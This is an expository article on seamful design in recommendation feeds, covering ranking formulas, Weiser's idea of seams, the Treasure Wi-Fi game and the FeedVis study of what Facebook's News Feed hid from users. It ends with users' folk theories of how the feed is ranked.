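# Seamful design in recommendation systems: does showing users how a feed is chosen give them understanding and control?

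## How feeds are ranked, and where the idea of a seam comes from

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. On a social media platform, the result is a feed, a continuing list that the user scrolls through, usually with little sign of how the software chose the items. Seamful design, an approach from the study of human-computer interaction, deliberately shows users part of an automated process. Each visible hint of that process is called a seam. Large platforms have mostly chosen seamless design instead, which hides the process so that use feels effortless.

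Researchers developed the vocabulary of seamful design in the 1990s and early 2000s for handheld computers and patchy wireless networks. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues later applied it to feeds with FeedVis, a tool that showed Facebook users what the ranking had left out. People who build such tools hope that users who can see something of how a feed is chosen will understand it better and have more say in it. A design can achieve one of these aims without the other.

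### From candidates to a sorted list

When someone opens an app, the recommendation system first gathers candidates: posts by accounts the user follows, posts in the user's groups, and often posts by strangers that resemble things the user has watched before. It predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, for example by liking, commenting on or hiding it. It then combines these predictions into one score per post and shows the posts with the highest scores first. Many platforms also apply extra rules after scoring, such as one that keeps a single account from filling the screen. What the user does with the posts becomes data for later predictions.

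The simplest way to compute a score is a weighted sum of signals:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a signal, a number that describes the post, the user or the relation between them. Each w is a weight, which sets how much that signal counts. In an invented example, the platform's engineers give a like a weight of 1, a comment a weight of 5 and a hide a weight of −20. A friend's holiday photo has a predicted 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 0.1% of a hide, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.28. A quarrelsome political post has a 5% chance of a like, 8% of a comment and 0.4% of a hide, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.37 and ranks above the photo. If the engineers cut the weight of a comment from 5 to 2, the photo scores 0.22 and the political post 0.13, so the order flips even though the user has done nothing different.

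Weights like these are one way a platform's goals shape the feed. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, describes how she and her co-authors, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, reviewed dozens of patents, academic papers, leaked design documents and company blog posts on Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube. They identified four choices that designers make differently: how far to favour active responses such as commenting over passive watching, how narrowly to fit posts to one person's interests, how much unfamiliar material to mix in, and how strongly to prefer new posts. Users feel the effects of these choices without being able to name them. For instance, people tend to cut intense sessions short, so a platform that maximises watching time, as YouTube does, also tends to recommend calmer material.

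If a feed is ranked by a weighted sum of simple signals, anyone who has the weights can work out why one post beat another. Modern rankers are much harder to interpret because the signals are themselves the output of machine-learned models. The 8% chance of a comment, for example, might come from a neural network that uses many facts about the user and the post. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions fit past behaviour. The effect of any one input then depends on all the others, so following a football club may raise the predicted interest in a match report for one user and barely change it for another. Retraining on fresh data can shift these effects. Even if a company published every weight in its formula, an outsider would still not know how the network produced the 8%.

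This technical opacity is only one reason users do not understand their feeds. Some do not know that an algorithm selects the posts they see, and assume the feed shows everything their friends wrote. Others know that an algorithm selects posts but have no idea how, which Edelson thinks is true of most users. Even someone who has read an accurate account of the ranking may not know how their own actions affect it.

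These gaps need different remedies. A one-line notice can tell people that a ranking exists. To explain how the ranking works, Edelson and her co-authors propose a "feed card", a kind of nutrition label that lists what a feed draws on and which goals its designers put first. Neither would help a user who has just pressed "not interested" under a cooking video and wonders whether it had any effect. That button is a preference control, meaning any setting, slider, button or text request by which a user tells the system what to show more or less of. Its effect is hard for the user to see because new posts arrive all the time, the system may add unfamiliar items to test the user's reaction, and the user never sees the feed that would have appeared without the press. If fewer cooking videos appear the next day, the cause could be the button or chance.

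### Invisible tools and beautiful seams

The word "seam" came into computing through Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. In the late 1980s he started a programme there on ubiquitous computing, his term for replacing the single machine on a desk with hundreds of small networked devices per person, spread through the home and office. In *The World is Not a Desktop*, Weiser (1993) argued that a good tool is invisible, in the sense that its user thinks about the task and forgets the tool, as people do with eyeglasses. He rejected the idea of the computer as a granter of wishes, and one of the wishes he mocked is very nearly the promise of a personalised feed: "I wish my computer would only show me what I am interested in."

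Weiser's reasons apply only partly to feeds. In *Building Invisible Interfaces*, the slides for a talk, Weiser (1994) objected that the idea of computers that magically meet our desires assumes people can articulate everything important to them. A learned ranker avoids this problem because it picks up habits that users never put into words. The objection applies more strongly to preference controls that ask users to type out what they want.

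The same slides list "seamless" as a misleading concept. Weiser asked whether a seamless building would be one in which you never notice that you have moved from place to place. He wrote that making everything the same is easy, while letting everything be itself alongside other things is hard, and that the goal should be "seamful systems, with beautiful seams". This seems to conflict with his praise of invisible tools. Chalmers and MacColl, in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, a 2003 paper from the University of Glasgow, resolve the conflict with an example that Weiser used around the laboratory. In it, a paint program and a text editor work together so well that someone can brush a few letters with the paint tool, run the editor's search-and-replace on them, and then wash colour over the result. The work is uninterrupted, but both tools keep their own character and the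 user knows which one they are using. Weiser disliked bland compatibility, where each tool loses whatever the others cannot do.

Industry and research funders adopted Weiser's idea of invisibility and dropped the rest of his vision. Chalmers and MacColl quote IBM, a leading journal's website and a European Union research programme all promising seamless integration as if it were simply what Weiser had asked for. Their own proposal was more practical than his. They argued that people run into inaccurate sensors and gaps in network coverage whether or not designers admit these limits, so designers might as well show some of them and let people make use of them. The bars on a mobile phone, for example, show signal strength, so a caller with a weak signal can walk to the window. Phones normally hide the switch from one transmitter to the next, which few callers want to know about, but some phones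 could display the current transmitter for people who were interested, including one of the two authors.

A museum system built by Chalmers and MacColl's own group caused problems because it hid a seam, the uncertainty in its location readings. The system let a visitor with a handheld computer tour an exhibition in Glasgow with two remote visitors, one in a virtual-reality model and one on the web, and it showed everyone's position on a map. Ultrasonic sensors located the visitor in the room. Half of the readings fell within about half a metre of the true position and 95% within 1.83 metres, but the map showed that visitor as a sharp point, which sometimes jumped by as much as two metres. The remote visitors had trouble telling what their companion was looking at. Chalmers and MacColl called their own design "excessively seamless" and thought a blurred area would have served people better.

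They borrowed their colleague Steve Benford's list of four policies for presenting uncertain information. A pessimistic design shows only what is known to be correct, an optimistic one shows everything as if it were correct, a cautious one marks the uncertainty, and an opportunistic one exploits it. An ordinary feed follows the optimistic policy, because the top post looks the same whether the system had good evidence or little evidence for predicting a strong response.

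People also find seams that no designer meant to show. In a 2001 street game in Sheffield, three professional performers, tracked by GPS, chased up to twenty online players at a time across a shared map. The GPS error averaged 12.4 metres and reached 106 metres in the worst spots. By the second day the runners had learned where reception was good, and they waited for players to enter those areas before trying to catch them. The online players, most of whom stayed in the game for a far shorter time, never took the error into account. The runners learned to use it because they had two days to do so and could compare notes. Some heavy users of a platform come to know its ranking better than casual users in the same way.

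### A game played at the edge of the network

The Glasgow group went on to build a game based on the seam. *Seamful Game* (Chalmers, Bell and colleagues) describes an early version, which grew into a game named Treasure. *Picking Pockets on the Lawn* (Barkhuus, Chalmers and colleagues) reports a trial of Treasure in which nine teams of two played nine fifteen-minute games on and around a large lawn. About half of the ground had good Wi-Fi.

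Each player carried a handheld computer showing a map scattered with virtual coins, many of them outside the network. Players could pick up a coin anywhere by running to it, but could bank it only by uploading it from inside the network. A stronger signal made the upload more likely to succeed. Inside the network, an opponent could also walk up and steal a player's unbanked coins. Two teammates who uploaded within three seconds of each other got double points.

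The interface showed players the network in two ways. Signal bars gave the strength at the player's own position. A coloured layer on the map (green for strong, yellow for moderate, red for weak or none) built up from measurements that all the players' devices took as they moved around. Chalmers and colleagues write that the bars let a player think "I can upload my coins here", while the map lets the player think "there". In a feed, a short note on why one post appeared is like the bars. A view of everything the ranking left out, such as FeedVis's, is closer to the map because it lets people compare the posts they saw with those they could have seen.

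Players improved over successive games. The four teams that played three games raised their average score from 650 to 684 and then to 733, and experienced teams generally beat newcomers. Some players became what Barkhuus and colleagues call hunters, who ranged widely for coins, often beyond coverage, and came back to upload a large haul carefully. In their third games, hunters averaged 480 points, compared with 367 for all players. But because everyone in the trial had the coverage map, we can't tell from the scores how much the map helped and how much was due to practice. Players also used their growing skill against each other. Thefts rose from 0.9 per person in the first game to 5.3 in the third, and double-points uploads fell from 2.33 per team to 0.25, because standing next to a teammate who was carrying many coins now attracted thieves.

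In the early version, a player who tried to upload outside the network lost every coin in hand. In the trial, the penalty for a failed upload was very small, and experienced players began pressing the button repeatedly without much regard for where they stood. They had less need to know where the network ended because a wrong guess did little harm. Wrong guesses about a feed also do little harm, since users can quickly scroll past an unwanted post, and that may be a reason to expect modest interest in whatever seams a platform shows.

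### What to reveal, and what to measure

A designer who wants to show seams can't show them all and has to choose among them. Sarah Inman and David Ribes focused on that choice in a 2019 study of the whole debate. *Undoing Seamlessness* (Hengesbach, 2022) quotes their summary, in which seamless design stands for clarity, simplicity and consistency, and seamful design for "configurability, user appropriation, and revelation of complexity, ambiguity, or inconsistency". (Appropriation here means that people put a system to uses its designers did not plan.) Inman and Ribes treat the two as complements and speak of strategic revelation and concealment. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Seamful XAI*, take this to mean that the designer has to decide what to show, what to hide, and how and when to show it.

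Ehsan and colleagues apply the idea to artificial intelligence and define a seam as a mismatch between what developers assumed and the conditions in which people use the system. In their example, a bank's software rejects a good customer because he has four active loans. The software still applies an old limit of three, although new regulations allow five. An explanation of the decision would look sound to the loan officer, but if she knew the limit was out of date, she could send the case for manual review.

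The loan example keeps something of the old Wi-Fi sense of a seam, a limit that nobody particularly wanted. No one at Glasgow decided where the signal should fade, and a player who doubted the coverage map could walk over and check. Much of what a feed hides, however, is decided by the platform's staff. They set how much a comment counts in the ranking and can change it overnight, and their employer earns money from the result. Strategic revelation is therefore rather different on a platform, because the same company picks which seams to reveal. It has reasons to pick flattering ones, and users can't check for themselves as the Glasgow players could.

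Whether a seam helps users depends on which outcome one has in mind. Studies of feeds measure at least four, including understanding and trust. Understanding is how well a person's account of the system matches what it does, and a researcher can test it by asking which of two posts would rank higher and why. Trust is willingness to rely on the system, and more trust is better only if the system deserves it. Ehsan and colleagues cite repeated findings that popular kinds of explanation can lead people to rely too much on an AI system when its predictions are wrong.

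Perceived control is how much influence users feel they have, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Actual control is how much a user's action changes what the system shows, which should be measured in the feed itself. Results from the Treasure trial hint that the two can differ. One player disliked her first game because she could not tell where the signal was. She liked her third game best, explaining, "You feel more in control of, like, what you are doing", and her team won it. However, Barkhuus and colleagues found that across the trial, new ways of playing made the games more exciting but did not always bring more points. Users can also have more control than they perceive. Someone who lingers over videos of car crashes may be changing their feed quite a lot without any sense of doing so.

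A simple way to measure the effect of a preference control is to compare two accounts that behave identically, except that one presses "not interested" on cooking videos. If cooking videos then make up 30% of the feed without the press and 27% with it, the button removed a tenth of the unwanted material. But a user who saw a friendly confirmation message might report feeling just as much in control at 27% as at 3%.

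## FeedVis: showing Facebook users what their feed had left out

By 2013 Facebook had been filtering its News Feed, the list of posts on its home page, for years, and many regular users had never noticed. *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness* (Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues, 2014) describes a party of academics where almost nobody knew about the filter. A professor of medicine asked, "Why in the world would they do that?", and even some computer science graduate students had no idea. The group, which included Eslami, estimated from early survey work that fewer than 25% of regular users knew. They proposed, among other things, showing people the hidden process and then studying how the knowledge affected their use of the site.

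Nobody outside Facebook could inspect the feed's ranking. *A Social Science Audit for Facebook's News Feed?* (Matias, 2014) reports a talk in which Christian Sandvig, a member of the team, discussed ways around this. A copy of the code would be of little use without the data it processes, and companies change their code all the time. Researchers who copied pages automatically or set up fake accounts could be prosecuted under American computer-fraud law. Sandvig preferred to work with users, who could give a research app permission to read their accounts.

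### Two columns and four views

That app was FeedVis. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, a 2015 conference paper, explain how it worked. When a participant logged in, FeedVis sent requests to Facebook's application programming interface (API), the channel through which outside software could ask for the platform's data. One request fetched the participant's own News Feed, and the posts that came back were the "shown stories". (A story is any item in the feed, whether a photo, a status update or a like.) A separate request for each friend fetched everything the participant would have found by opening that friend's page. FeedVis pooled these lists into "all stories" and used the identification number on each post to work out which ones had reached the News Feed. The rest were hidden:

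hidden stories = all stories − shown stories

Both lists were approximations. Participants might never have scrolled far enough to see some of the shown stories, though they remembered nearly all of the randomly chosen ones the team asked about. Facebook allowed only 600 requests a minute, so the lists covered a week at most, and less for people with many friends. "All stories" also lacked anything Facebook had removed as spam, which Sandvig told his audience the team had no way to recover. It held only posts the participant was allowed to see, so if a friend's post was in the list but missing from the feed, the friend had not withheld it.

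Participants first saw the Content View, which showed the two lists side by side. The right column held the shown stories on a blue background, and the left column held all stories, with the hidden ones in white. Karahalios later said the full list was about three times as long as the shown one, according to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios*, hurried notes on a 2017 talk. Web Foundation (2018) found a wider gap, with its Facebook test accounts receiving on average one in six of the posts from the pages they followed.

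The Friend View sorted friends, rather than posts, into three groups by the share of their stories that had reached the participant's feed: "rarely shown" (0–10%), "sometimes shown" (45–55%), and "mostly shown" (90–100%). By these definitions, a friend with 30% of their stories shown belongs to no group.

In the last two views, participants could indicate what they would have preferred. The Friend Rearrangement View let them move friends between the three groups. The Content Rearrangement View picked ten shown and ten hidden stories at random and let them move any of these from one set to the other.

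### Who knew about the filter

The team recruited 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas to roughly match the US population on gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Twenty-one worked or studied at the University of Illinois, and the other 19 included homemakers, servers and performers. All but one used Facebook every day. Each participant spent one to three hours in the lab and earned $10 an hour.

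Before showing participants the FeedVis views, the researchers tested whether they knew that Facebook filtered the News Feed. They asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public story, and to say whether it would appear in their feed. They also asked why participants might have missed friends' posts in the past. Twenty-five of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know about the filtering. These participants expected to find Sarah's story in their feed, and thought that if they missed it, they must have scrolled too fast or visited too seldom.

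The 62.5% figure is rough because the sample of 40 was not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Matias describes the same group as "not aware or uncertain", which is a looser category. The misunderstanding also appeared outside Champaign. A student in MediaShift's *New Research Shows Students Are Largely Unaware of News Personalization* (2017) gave the same explanation: "I'm probably just missing my friends' posts if I don't see them."

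Later surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether awareness has risen. Meyer (2018) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 53% of adult American Facebook users said they did not understand well why some posts appear and others do not. The Lisbon Council's *Attitudes towards social media algorithms* summarises a 2025 survey of 3,351 people in five EU countries, in which 42% said they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds. Those people may still have known that the algorithms existed.

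The 15 participants who knew that Facebook filtered their feed had mostly worked it out themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. One of them had about 900 friends and felt that only 30 ever appeared. Seven reasoned that Facebook had too much content for a feed to show it all. Only three had learned of the filter from other people or the news.

Eslami and colleagues then looked for habits that separated the two groups.

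| | Knew of the filter (15 people) | Did not know (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average visits to Facebook per day | 27.2 | 6.9 |
| Posted stories at least occasionally | 15 | some, not all |
| Had used a setting to adjust the feed | 15 | 19 |
| Managed a Facebook page or group | 7 | 0 |

They called these four habits active engagement. They also compared three passive measures: years on Facebook, number of friends, and the share of friends' stories that Facebook had shown. The groups did not differ noticeably on any of the three. The researchers concluded that seeing a filtered feed is not enough to reveal the filter, and that users must engage actively to discover it on their own.

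Other research supports the first half of that conclusion. In an experiment on Reddit's feed of popular posts, *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that a post's rank strongly influenced which posts people picked, though they rarely gave rank as a reason. The second half is less certain. The habits did go with knowing about the filter, but people who already know about a filter have a reason to look for its settings. Opening Facebook 27 times a day may also be heavy exposure rather than active engagement, in which case exposure did go with awareness. And 19 of the 25 participants who didn't know Facebook was filtering their feed had used a feed setting.

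Awareness was more closely linked with managing a page than with using settings. (The published table swaps the chi-square values for these two habits. The counts give 14.14 for page management and 4.23 for settings, where a higher value means a stronger association.) People who run a page can see its "post reach", the number of users in whose News Feed a post appeared. All seven page managers knew of the filter, and they said such figures had led them to suspect it. Post reach is a seam in Facebook's ordinary product, and seeing it may have made these seven people aware of filtering that other participants had not noticed in years of scrolling.

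### Friends who had seemed silent

Fifteen of the 25 unaware participants were very surprised at the length of the left-hand column. One compared it to "waking up in 'the Matrix'".

Eleven participants were surprised about particular people. Seven had believed that certain friends never posted. One thought that a friend with family troubles had deactivated her account. Others had decided that a friend did not want to share things with them. The paper takes its title from a participant who had assumed this about someone and then found her posts. "I have never seen her post anything!" she said. Eslami and colleagues suggest that whenever a Facebook developer adjusts a parameter, it may be that "someone somewhere wrongly starts to believe themselves to be unloved".

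These corrections are the study's firmest result. They needed no comparison group because participants could see on the screen that a friend had posted, that they had access to the post, and that Facebook had left it out of their feed.

Nineteen participants, including some who already knew about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry at what they had missed. One said she would have offered a friend support if she had seen the friend's post. Another found a brother listed as only "sometimes shown". Nine thought Facebook should not decide what they saw, while a few accepted the filtering in return for a free service.

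Participants disagreed much more with Facebook's treatment of friends than with its choice of stories. When they rearranged the two, they moved an average of 43% of friends to another group but only 17% of stories, or three or four of the twenty on display. These percentages are not quite comparable, because there were three groups for friends and two for stories, so random sorting would move two-thirds of friends but only half of stories. Adjusting for this narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since participants moved about two-thirds as many friends as random sorting would and about one-third as many stories.

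Eslami and colleagues take the 43% as a sign that the ranking failed to capture how strongly people felt about which friends should appear. That is plausible, but users were also judging different things in the two views, friends in one and posts in the other. Someone asked about a brother thinks of the relationship, and may want to see "more" of him without caring about the birthday greeting he left on a stranger's page. The same user could therefore give conflicting instructions to a preference control that works by person and one that works by post.

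During the session, 21 of the 40 participants came to appreciate the filter. The hidden stories included many likes, comments and birthday messages between other people, which they were glad to have missed. "Honestly I have nothing to change which I'm surprised!" said one who had expected the worst. But FeedVis compared Facebook's filtered feed with an unfiltered one. Almost any sensible filter would look good in that comparison, so the participants' approval is weak evidence that Facebook's ranking was better than some other ranking.

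In *Fiddler*, a follow-on tool for Twitter, Zhang (2015) asked users about tweets from people they did not follow. Twitter at the time added these tweets to a user's timeline whenever someone the user followed retweeted them. On average, users wanted only 27% of them. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but it seems that people can be fairly content with what a platform removes and much less content with what it adds.

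### What participants said they did next

Eslami and colleagues report e-mailing the participants two to six months after the lab sessions, but Matias dates the sessions to April–November 2013 and the follow-up to June 2014, which would make the gap at least seven months. The e-mail asked whether taking part had changed their satisfaction with the News Feed, and whether they had changed how they used Facebook. Thirty people replied.

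Twenty-one of them said they had begun trying to influence what they saw. Thirteen had started using News Feed settings for the first time, mostly to switch from "Top Stories", the ranked feed, to "Most Recent", which showed posts in chronological order. Ten had changed how they dealt with friends. Some became choosier about pressing "like" because they now expected it to affect which posts appeared later, while a few liked more posts to keep seeing a friend's posts. Participants who had already known about the filter reported similar changes, and said they had learned things from FeedVis that Facebook's own interface did not show.

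The paper reports that 25 people, or 83% of the 30 who replied, changed their behaviour. It also mentions nine who reported no change in their use, which would bring the total to 34. If nine is correct, the share who changed is 70%. Another ten people never replied, and if none of them changed anything, even the higher count of 25 would be only 62.5% of the original 40.

The wording of the e-mail may have influenced the replies too. Its two sample answers, liking more posts and switching to "Most Recent", were very close to what people wrote back. Nobody checked the replies against what people had done on Facebook. There was also no control group of similar people who had never seen FeedVis, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Hamilton and colleagues mention many news stories at the time, in the summer of 2013, about the successor to EdgeRank, Facebook's earlier ranking formula.

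Larger surveys do not settle whether knowing about algorithms makes people more active. Pierre and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2025), in *How Algorithmic Awareness Predicts Passive and Active Social Media Content Engagement Behavior*, surveyed 990 American adults and found that awareness predicted passive engagement, which in turn predicted active engagement. In *When knowing more means doing less* (2025), young American adults who knew more about algorithms worried more about misinformation and filter bubbles but did less. Both surveys measured associations at a single point in time, whereas the FeedVis study gave people new information and followed up with them afterwards. That approach is worth repeating with a control group.

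Twenty-four of the 30 said they were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before, and six said they were less satisfied. Eslami and colleagues write in their discussion that knowledge of the algorithm increased satisfaction over time. The published count can't support that claim, because it combines people whose satisfaction rose with people whose satisfaction stayed the same.

Some replies show how knowing about a filter could make Facebook more pleasant. One participant felt "less snubbed" when a post got no response, since her friends might never have seen it. Splinter's *Many, many Facebook users still don't know that their news feeds are* gives a less flattering explanation of the same remark, which is that the algorithm gives people a scapegoat for anything that goes wrong in their social lives. If so, satisfaction could rise even if users understood very little about the ranking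 and blamed it for a lack of responses that had other causes.

The six dissatisfied participants worried about what they might be missing, and this made some of them trust the feed less. Their lower trust may have been reasonable, given what they had learned. Three people used Facebook less. One of them, whose words gave the paper its title, stopped altogether because she felt that the company had lied to her by not showing her everything and not being open about its choices.

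Eslami and colleagues also report that awareness "bolstered overall feelings of control". Neither question in the e-mail asked about control, so this claim about perceived control can be based only on what people happened to mention. At least one participant instead felt "less empowered", because Facebook could change the rules at any time.

### Wishes that stayed inside the tool

FeedVis showed people which posts Facebook had left out, but not why. One participant wanted to know whether Facebook picked the posts it considered best for each user, and on what basis, but FeedVis could not show this. Participants came up with their own explanations, which the team's later paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, sorted into ten "folk theories". Nobody could check these against the real ranking. Participants therefore learned that a filter existed and what it had removed, which is a limited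 kind of understanding. Hamilton and colleagues had expected such a limit. They argued that if users need a full explanation before they can trust a system, researchers would have to reveal its designers' goals as well as the process.

The rearrangement views were similarly limited in the control they gave. Moving a brother into "mostly shown" recorded the participant's preference in FeedVis but didn't make the brother's posts any more likely to appear in the News Feed. So the study can't show whether people understand or trust a feed better when they see it respond to them. Testing that would require controls that change the feed.

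The tactics that participants adopted at home are just as hard to judge. Someone who liked a cousin's photos to keep seeing her posts could not easily tell whether it worked. Hamilton and colleagues had noted that a changed setting might take time to have a visible effect, and that Facebook might have altered the ranking in the meantime. The settings were also hard to find. "While the levers exist, people don't use them because they're hidden," Karahalios said in Grainger College of Engineering's *Uncovering online algorithms* (2015). Some participants who cut back on Facebook complained that it kept moving the "Most Recent" option.

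Later experiments altered the feed itself. For *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), researchers observed people's Twitter use for a week, then restricted each person to either the ranked or the chronological timeline for a week before switching them to the other. The ranked timeline contained less news, but its news sources were less extreme and less closely matched to the user's own politics. Several FeedVis participants had switched to "Most Recent" because they wanted an unfiltered feed. The Twitter result illustrates that a chronological feed also has a slant, which comes from the accounts a person has chosen to follow.

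Those choices may in turn depend on the feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a field experiment on X (formerly Twitter) that randomly assigned active users to a curated or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People with the curated feed began following conservative activist accounts and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. If a feed can change whom people follow, it may also change what they would ask for. The people whose wishes FeedVis recorded had used Facebook's ranking for years, and they might have sorted their friends differently after years with a different ranking.

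Researchers can no longer repeat the original study on Facebook in the same way. In April 2014, a year before Eslami and colleagues presented their paper, Facebook announced that it would stop giving outside apps meaningful access to users' News Feeds and to data about their friends. Hogan (2018), in *Social Media Giveth, Social Media Taketh Away*, found the news in a footnote about "rarely used endpoints" and argues that Facebook wanted control over the data more than it wanted to protect privacy. Still, FeedVis did raise a privacy problem, because it read the posts of all of a participant's friends when only the participant had signed a consent form.

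Changes to the News Feed have also made FeedVis's method harder to use. According to SpaceDaily, a November 2025 US court ruling on Meta, Facebook's owner, cited data showing that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing friends' content. They mostly watch short videos that the recommendation system selects. FeedVis could fill its left-hand column because the candidates were a finite list of friends' posts. To do the same for recommended video, it would have to list every public video that Facebook might have shown.

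## The argument for seams: folk theories and partial knowledge

The researchers who built FeedVis didn't know how Facebook's ranking worked, so they couldn't have explained it to their participants. They wanted to see what people could work out from a few clues. The case for seamful feeds is largely that knowledge people work out for themselves is worth having, even though it is partial and will sometimes be wrong.

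### A box with two switches

Hamilton and colleagues began with the delays and ranking changes that make it hard to see what a new setting does. They wrote that a user "can't even verify that the same process is in place" from one visit to the next.

This can mislead even careful users. Suppose someone hides three horoscopes on Monday and sees none on Friday. She can learn what hiding them did only if the ranking worked the same way on both days. If engineers changed it on Wednesday, the horoscopes may have disappeared for everyone, and she would wrongly credit her own clicks.

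Hamilton and colleagues likened the study they had in mind to a classroom exercise that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby devised in the 1950s. Ashby built a box with two switches and two lamps and challenged students to work out how the switches controlled the lamps, but they could not do it without opening the box. If the lamps had depended only on the positions of the switches, four tries would have been enough, one for each combination. Presumably, then, the box also had some internal state that changed as the students used it. A feed's internal state includes whatever the system has recorded about the user, and engineers can change how the feed works between tries.

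The box was still useful for studying how people reason. Hamilton and colleagues wanted to study this with a real feed, by letting users probe it and drawing a rough map of the ranking with them, which did not have to be accurate. They drew on the work of Kevin Lynch, a city planner who asked residents to sketch their cities from memory. A sketch that puts the station on the wrong side of the river would mislead a visitor, but it shows which places residents notice and how they would try to cross town.

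Usability experts once thought people should have an accurate mental model of a system, meaning a correct idea of how it works. Many had since given up on accuracy, partly because people can model one system in endless ways, and judged mental models by their usefulness instead. Hamilton and colleagues left open how much accuracy matters when people use a feed.

### Ten theories of one feed

The group took up that question in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), which reports interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw FeedVis. These are almost certainly the same 40 people as in the 2015 paper, since both papers describe a non-random sample of that size in which fewer than half knew about the filter. According to Joho the Blog, Karahalios also presented the findings together in her 2017 talk, covering the share who knew, then the theories, then the remark about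 waking up in the Matrix. The two papers should therefore be treated as one body of evidence, without counting the later one as a replication.

A folk theory is a user's informal explanation of how a system works. It guides what the user does, whether or not it is correct. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* lists the ten folk theories that the researchers identified and quotes participants on most of them.

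| Folk theory | What its holders believe |
|---|---|
| Personal Engagement | The more you interact with a friend, the more of that friend's posts you see. |
| Global Popularity | Posts that attract many likes and comments reach more people. |
| Format | The type of post matters, for example whether it has a photo or video attached. |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who resemble you, such as others in your rugby group. |
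| Original Content | A photo you upload yourself travels further than one you share from another page. |
| Control Panel | Your settings and past choices, such as hiding horoscopes, shape the feed. |
| Loud and Quiet Friends | Friends who post constantly crowd out friends who post rarely. |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything and can work out things you never told it, such as your politics. |
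| Fresh Blood | People who have just become your friends get extra exposure. |
| Randomness | Facebook picks a share of each friend's posts by chance. |

Many of these theories could be true together, since a ranking formula can include separate signals for popularity, the type of post and other factors. People who hold the same theory can also disagree on the details. One participant thought that attaching a photo or video cut a post's audience, while the Format Theory, as described in Joho the Blog's notes, holds that photos and films spread further.

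The 25 participants who had not known about the filter began with no theory of how it worked. After seeing FeedVis, they could quickly come up with theories, some of which drew on the tool itself. The Fresh Blood Theory, for instance, came from someone trying to explain why a new friend was in the "mostly shown" group, which exists only in FeedVis. A participant who had once hidden a daily horoscope reasoned that this might be why similar posts no longer appeared.

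The paper's title comes from a tactic based on the Personal Engagement Theory. One participant usually liked a post and then hid it, explaining, "I don't necessarily want to know all about it all the time." On this theory, a like pleases the friend but also leads Facebook to show more of the same, and hiding the post is a way to prevent that without removing the like.

Whether a user can like and then hide a post without changing the feed depends on weights that only the company knows. In the invented formula that ranked a holiday photo against a political post, a like had a weight of 1 and a hide a weight of −20. Suppose that liking and then hiding a friend's photo raises the predicted chance of a like on her next photo by 5 percentage points, and the predicted chance of a hide by 1 point. The next photo's score then changes by 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, from 0.28 to 0.13. The user wanted to leave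 the feed as it was but has pushed the friend's next photo well down it, and nothing on the screen shows this.

At the end of the session, the researchers asked participants how they would get particular results from the feed, such as making a cousin's story appear. Participants used only two of the ten theories in their plans, Personal Engagement and Control Panel. The others give someone reading a feed much less to do. Believing in Global Popularity doesn't help you see your cousin's posts unless you can get many other people to like them, and the Original Content Theory is useful to people who post. Eight of the 40 participants could think of no way to change the feed. One of them, who was asked about her cousin's story, said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

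In her talk, Karahalios called for seamful interfaces that lead people to theories they can act on, and for open channels that would let outsiders build tools to probe a ranking.

### Acting on a guess

Put together from the group's papers, the argument for seams runs roughly like this:

1. People act on theories about their feed, whether or not the theories are right.
2. A seamless feed gives them no clear feedback, so they can't find out which theories are wrong.
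3. Partial hints give them some evidence, which they can use to form, compare and revise theories.
4. People are therefore better off with a feed that shows some hints than with one that shows none, even if the hints fall far short of a full explanation.

There is good evidence that people act on their theories. Eslami and colleagues (2015) mention teenagers who added product names to their Facebook posts because they believed the ranking favoured commercial keywords. Other users blocked new mothers because they thought the mothers posted too many baby pictures. In fact, the pictures appeared so often because they were popular with other users.

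A wrong theory can also spread widely. Facebook's *No, Your News Feed Is Not Limited to Posts From 26 Friends* (2019) describes a message that users had been copying and pasting since late 2017. It warned that a "new algorithm" showed each person posts from only 25 or 26 friends, and asked readers to leave a comment to "bypass the system". With a list like FeedVis's, anyone could have quickly checked the warning by counting the friends on it. Without such a list, commenting may have seemed to work. If the ranking treated comments as a sign of closeness, friends who commented would have appeared more often afterwards, and the person who posted the message would have taken this as proof that the limit existed.

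The lack of feedback is harder to measure, but few people dispute it. Eslami and Karahalios (2017), in *Investigating Users’ Understanding of Invisible Algorithms and Designing around It*, argue that users who can't check their beliefs about an algorithm can't be sure what their actions do. In her dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems*, Eslami (filed as Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019) found that some users of opaque systems add seams themselves by pointing out to each other what the algorithm seems to be doing.

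Yelp, a review site, uses software to filter out some reviews. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how Yelp users worked together on the site to propose explanations of the filter, test them and report back. The paper recommends seamful design because people who can develop and test theories have more chances to discover that a system is biased. A study of individual users could easily miss this benefit, since one person's discovery can help people who never looked at a seam. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) describes how fans who organise to influence rankings also refine their theories through repeated testing, though it adds that the theories are often still not entirely accurate.

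Much less evidence supports the claim that hints lead people to better theories. The 2016 study recorded people's theories and plans but couldn't determine whether they were correct. Its abstract is suitably cautious, concluding that showing the process "may" make an interface easier to use, though with a more complex design.
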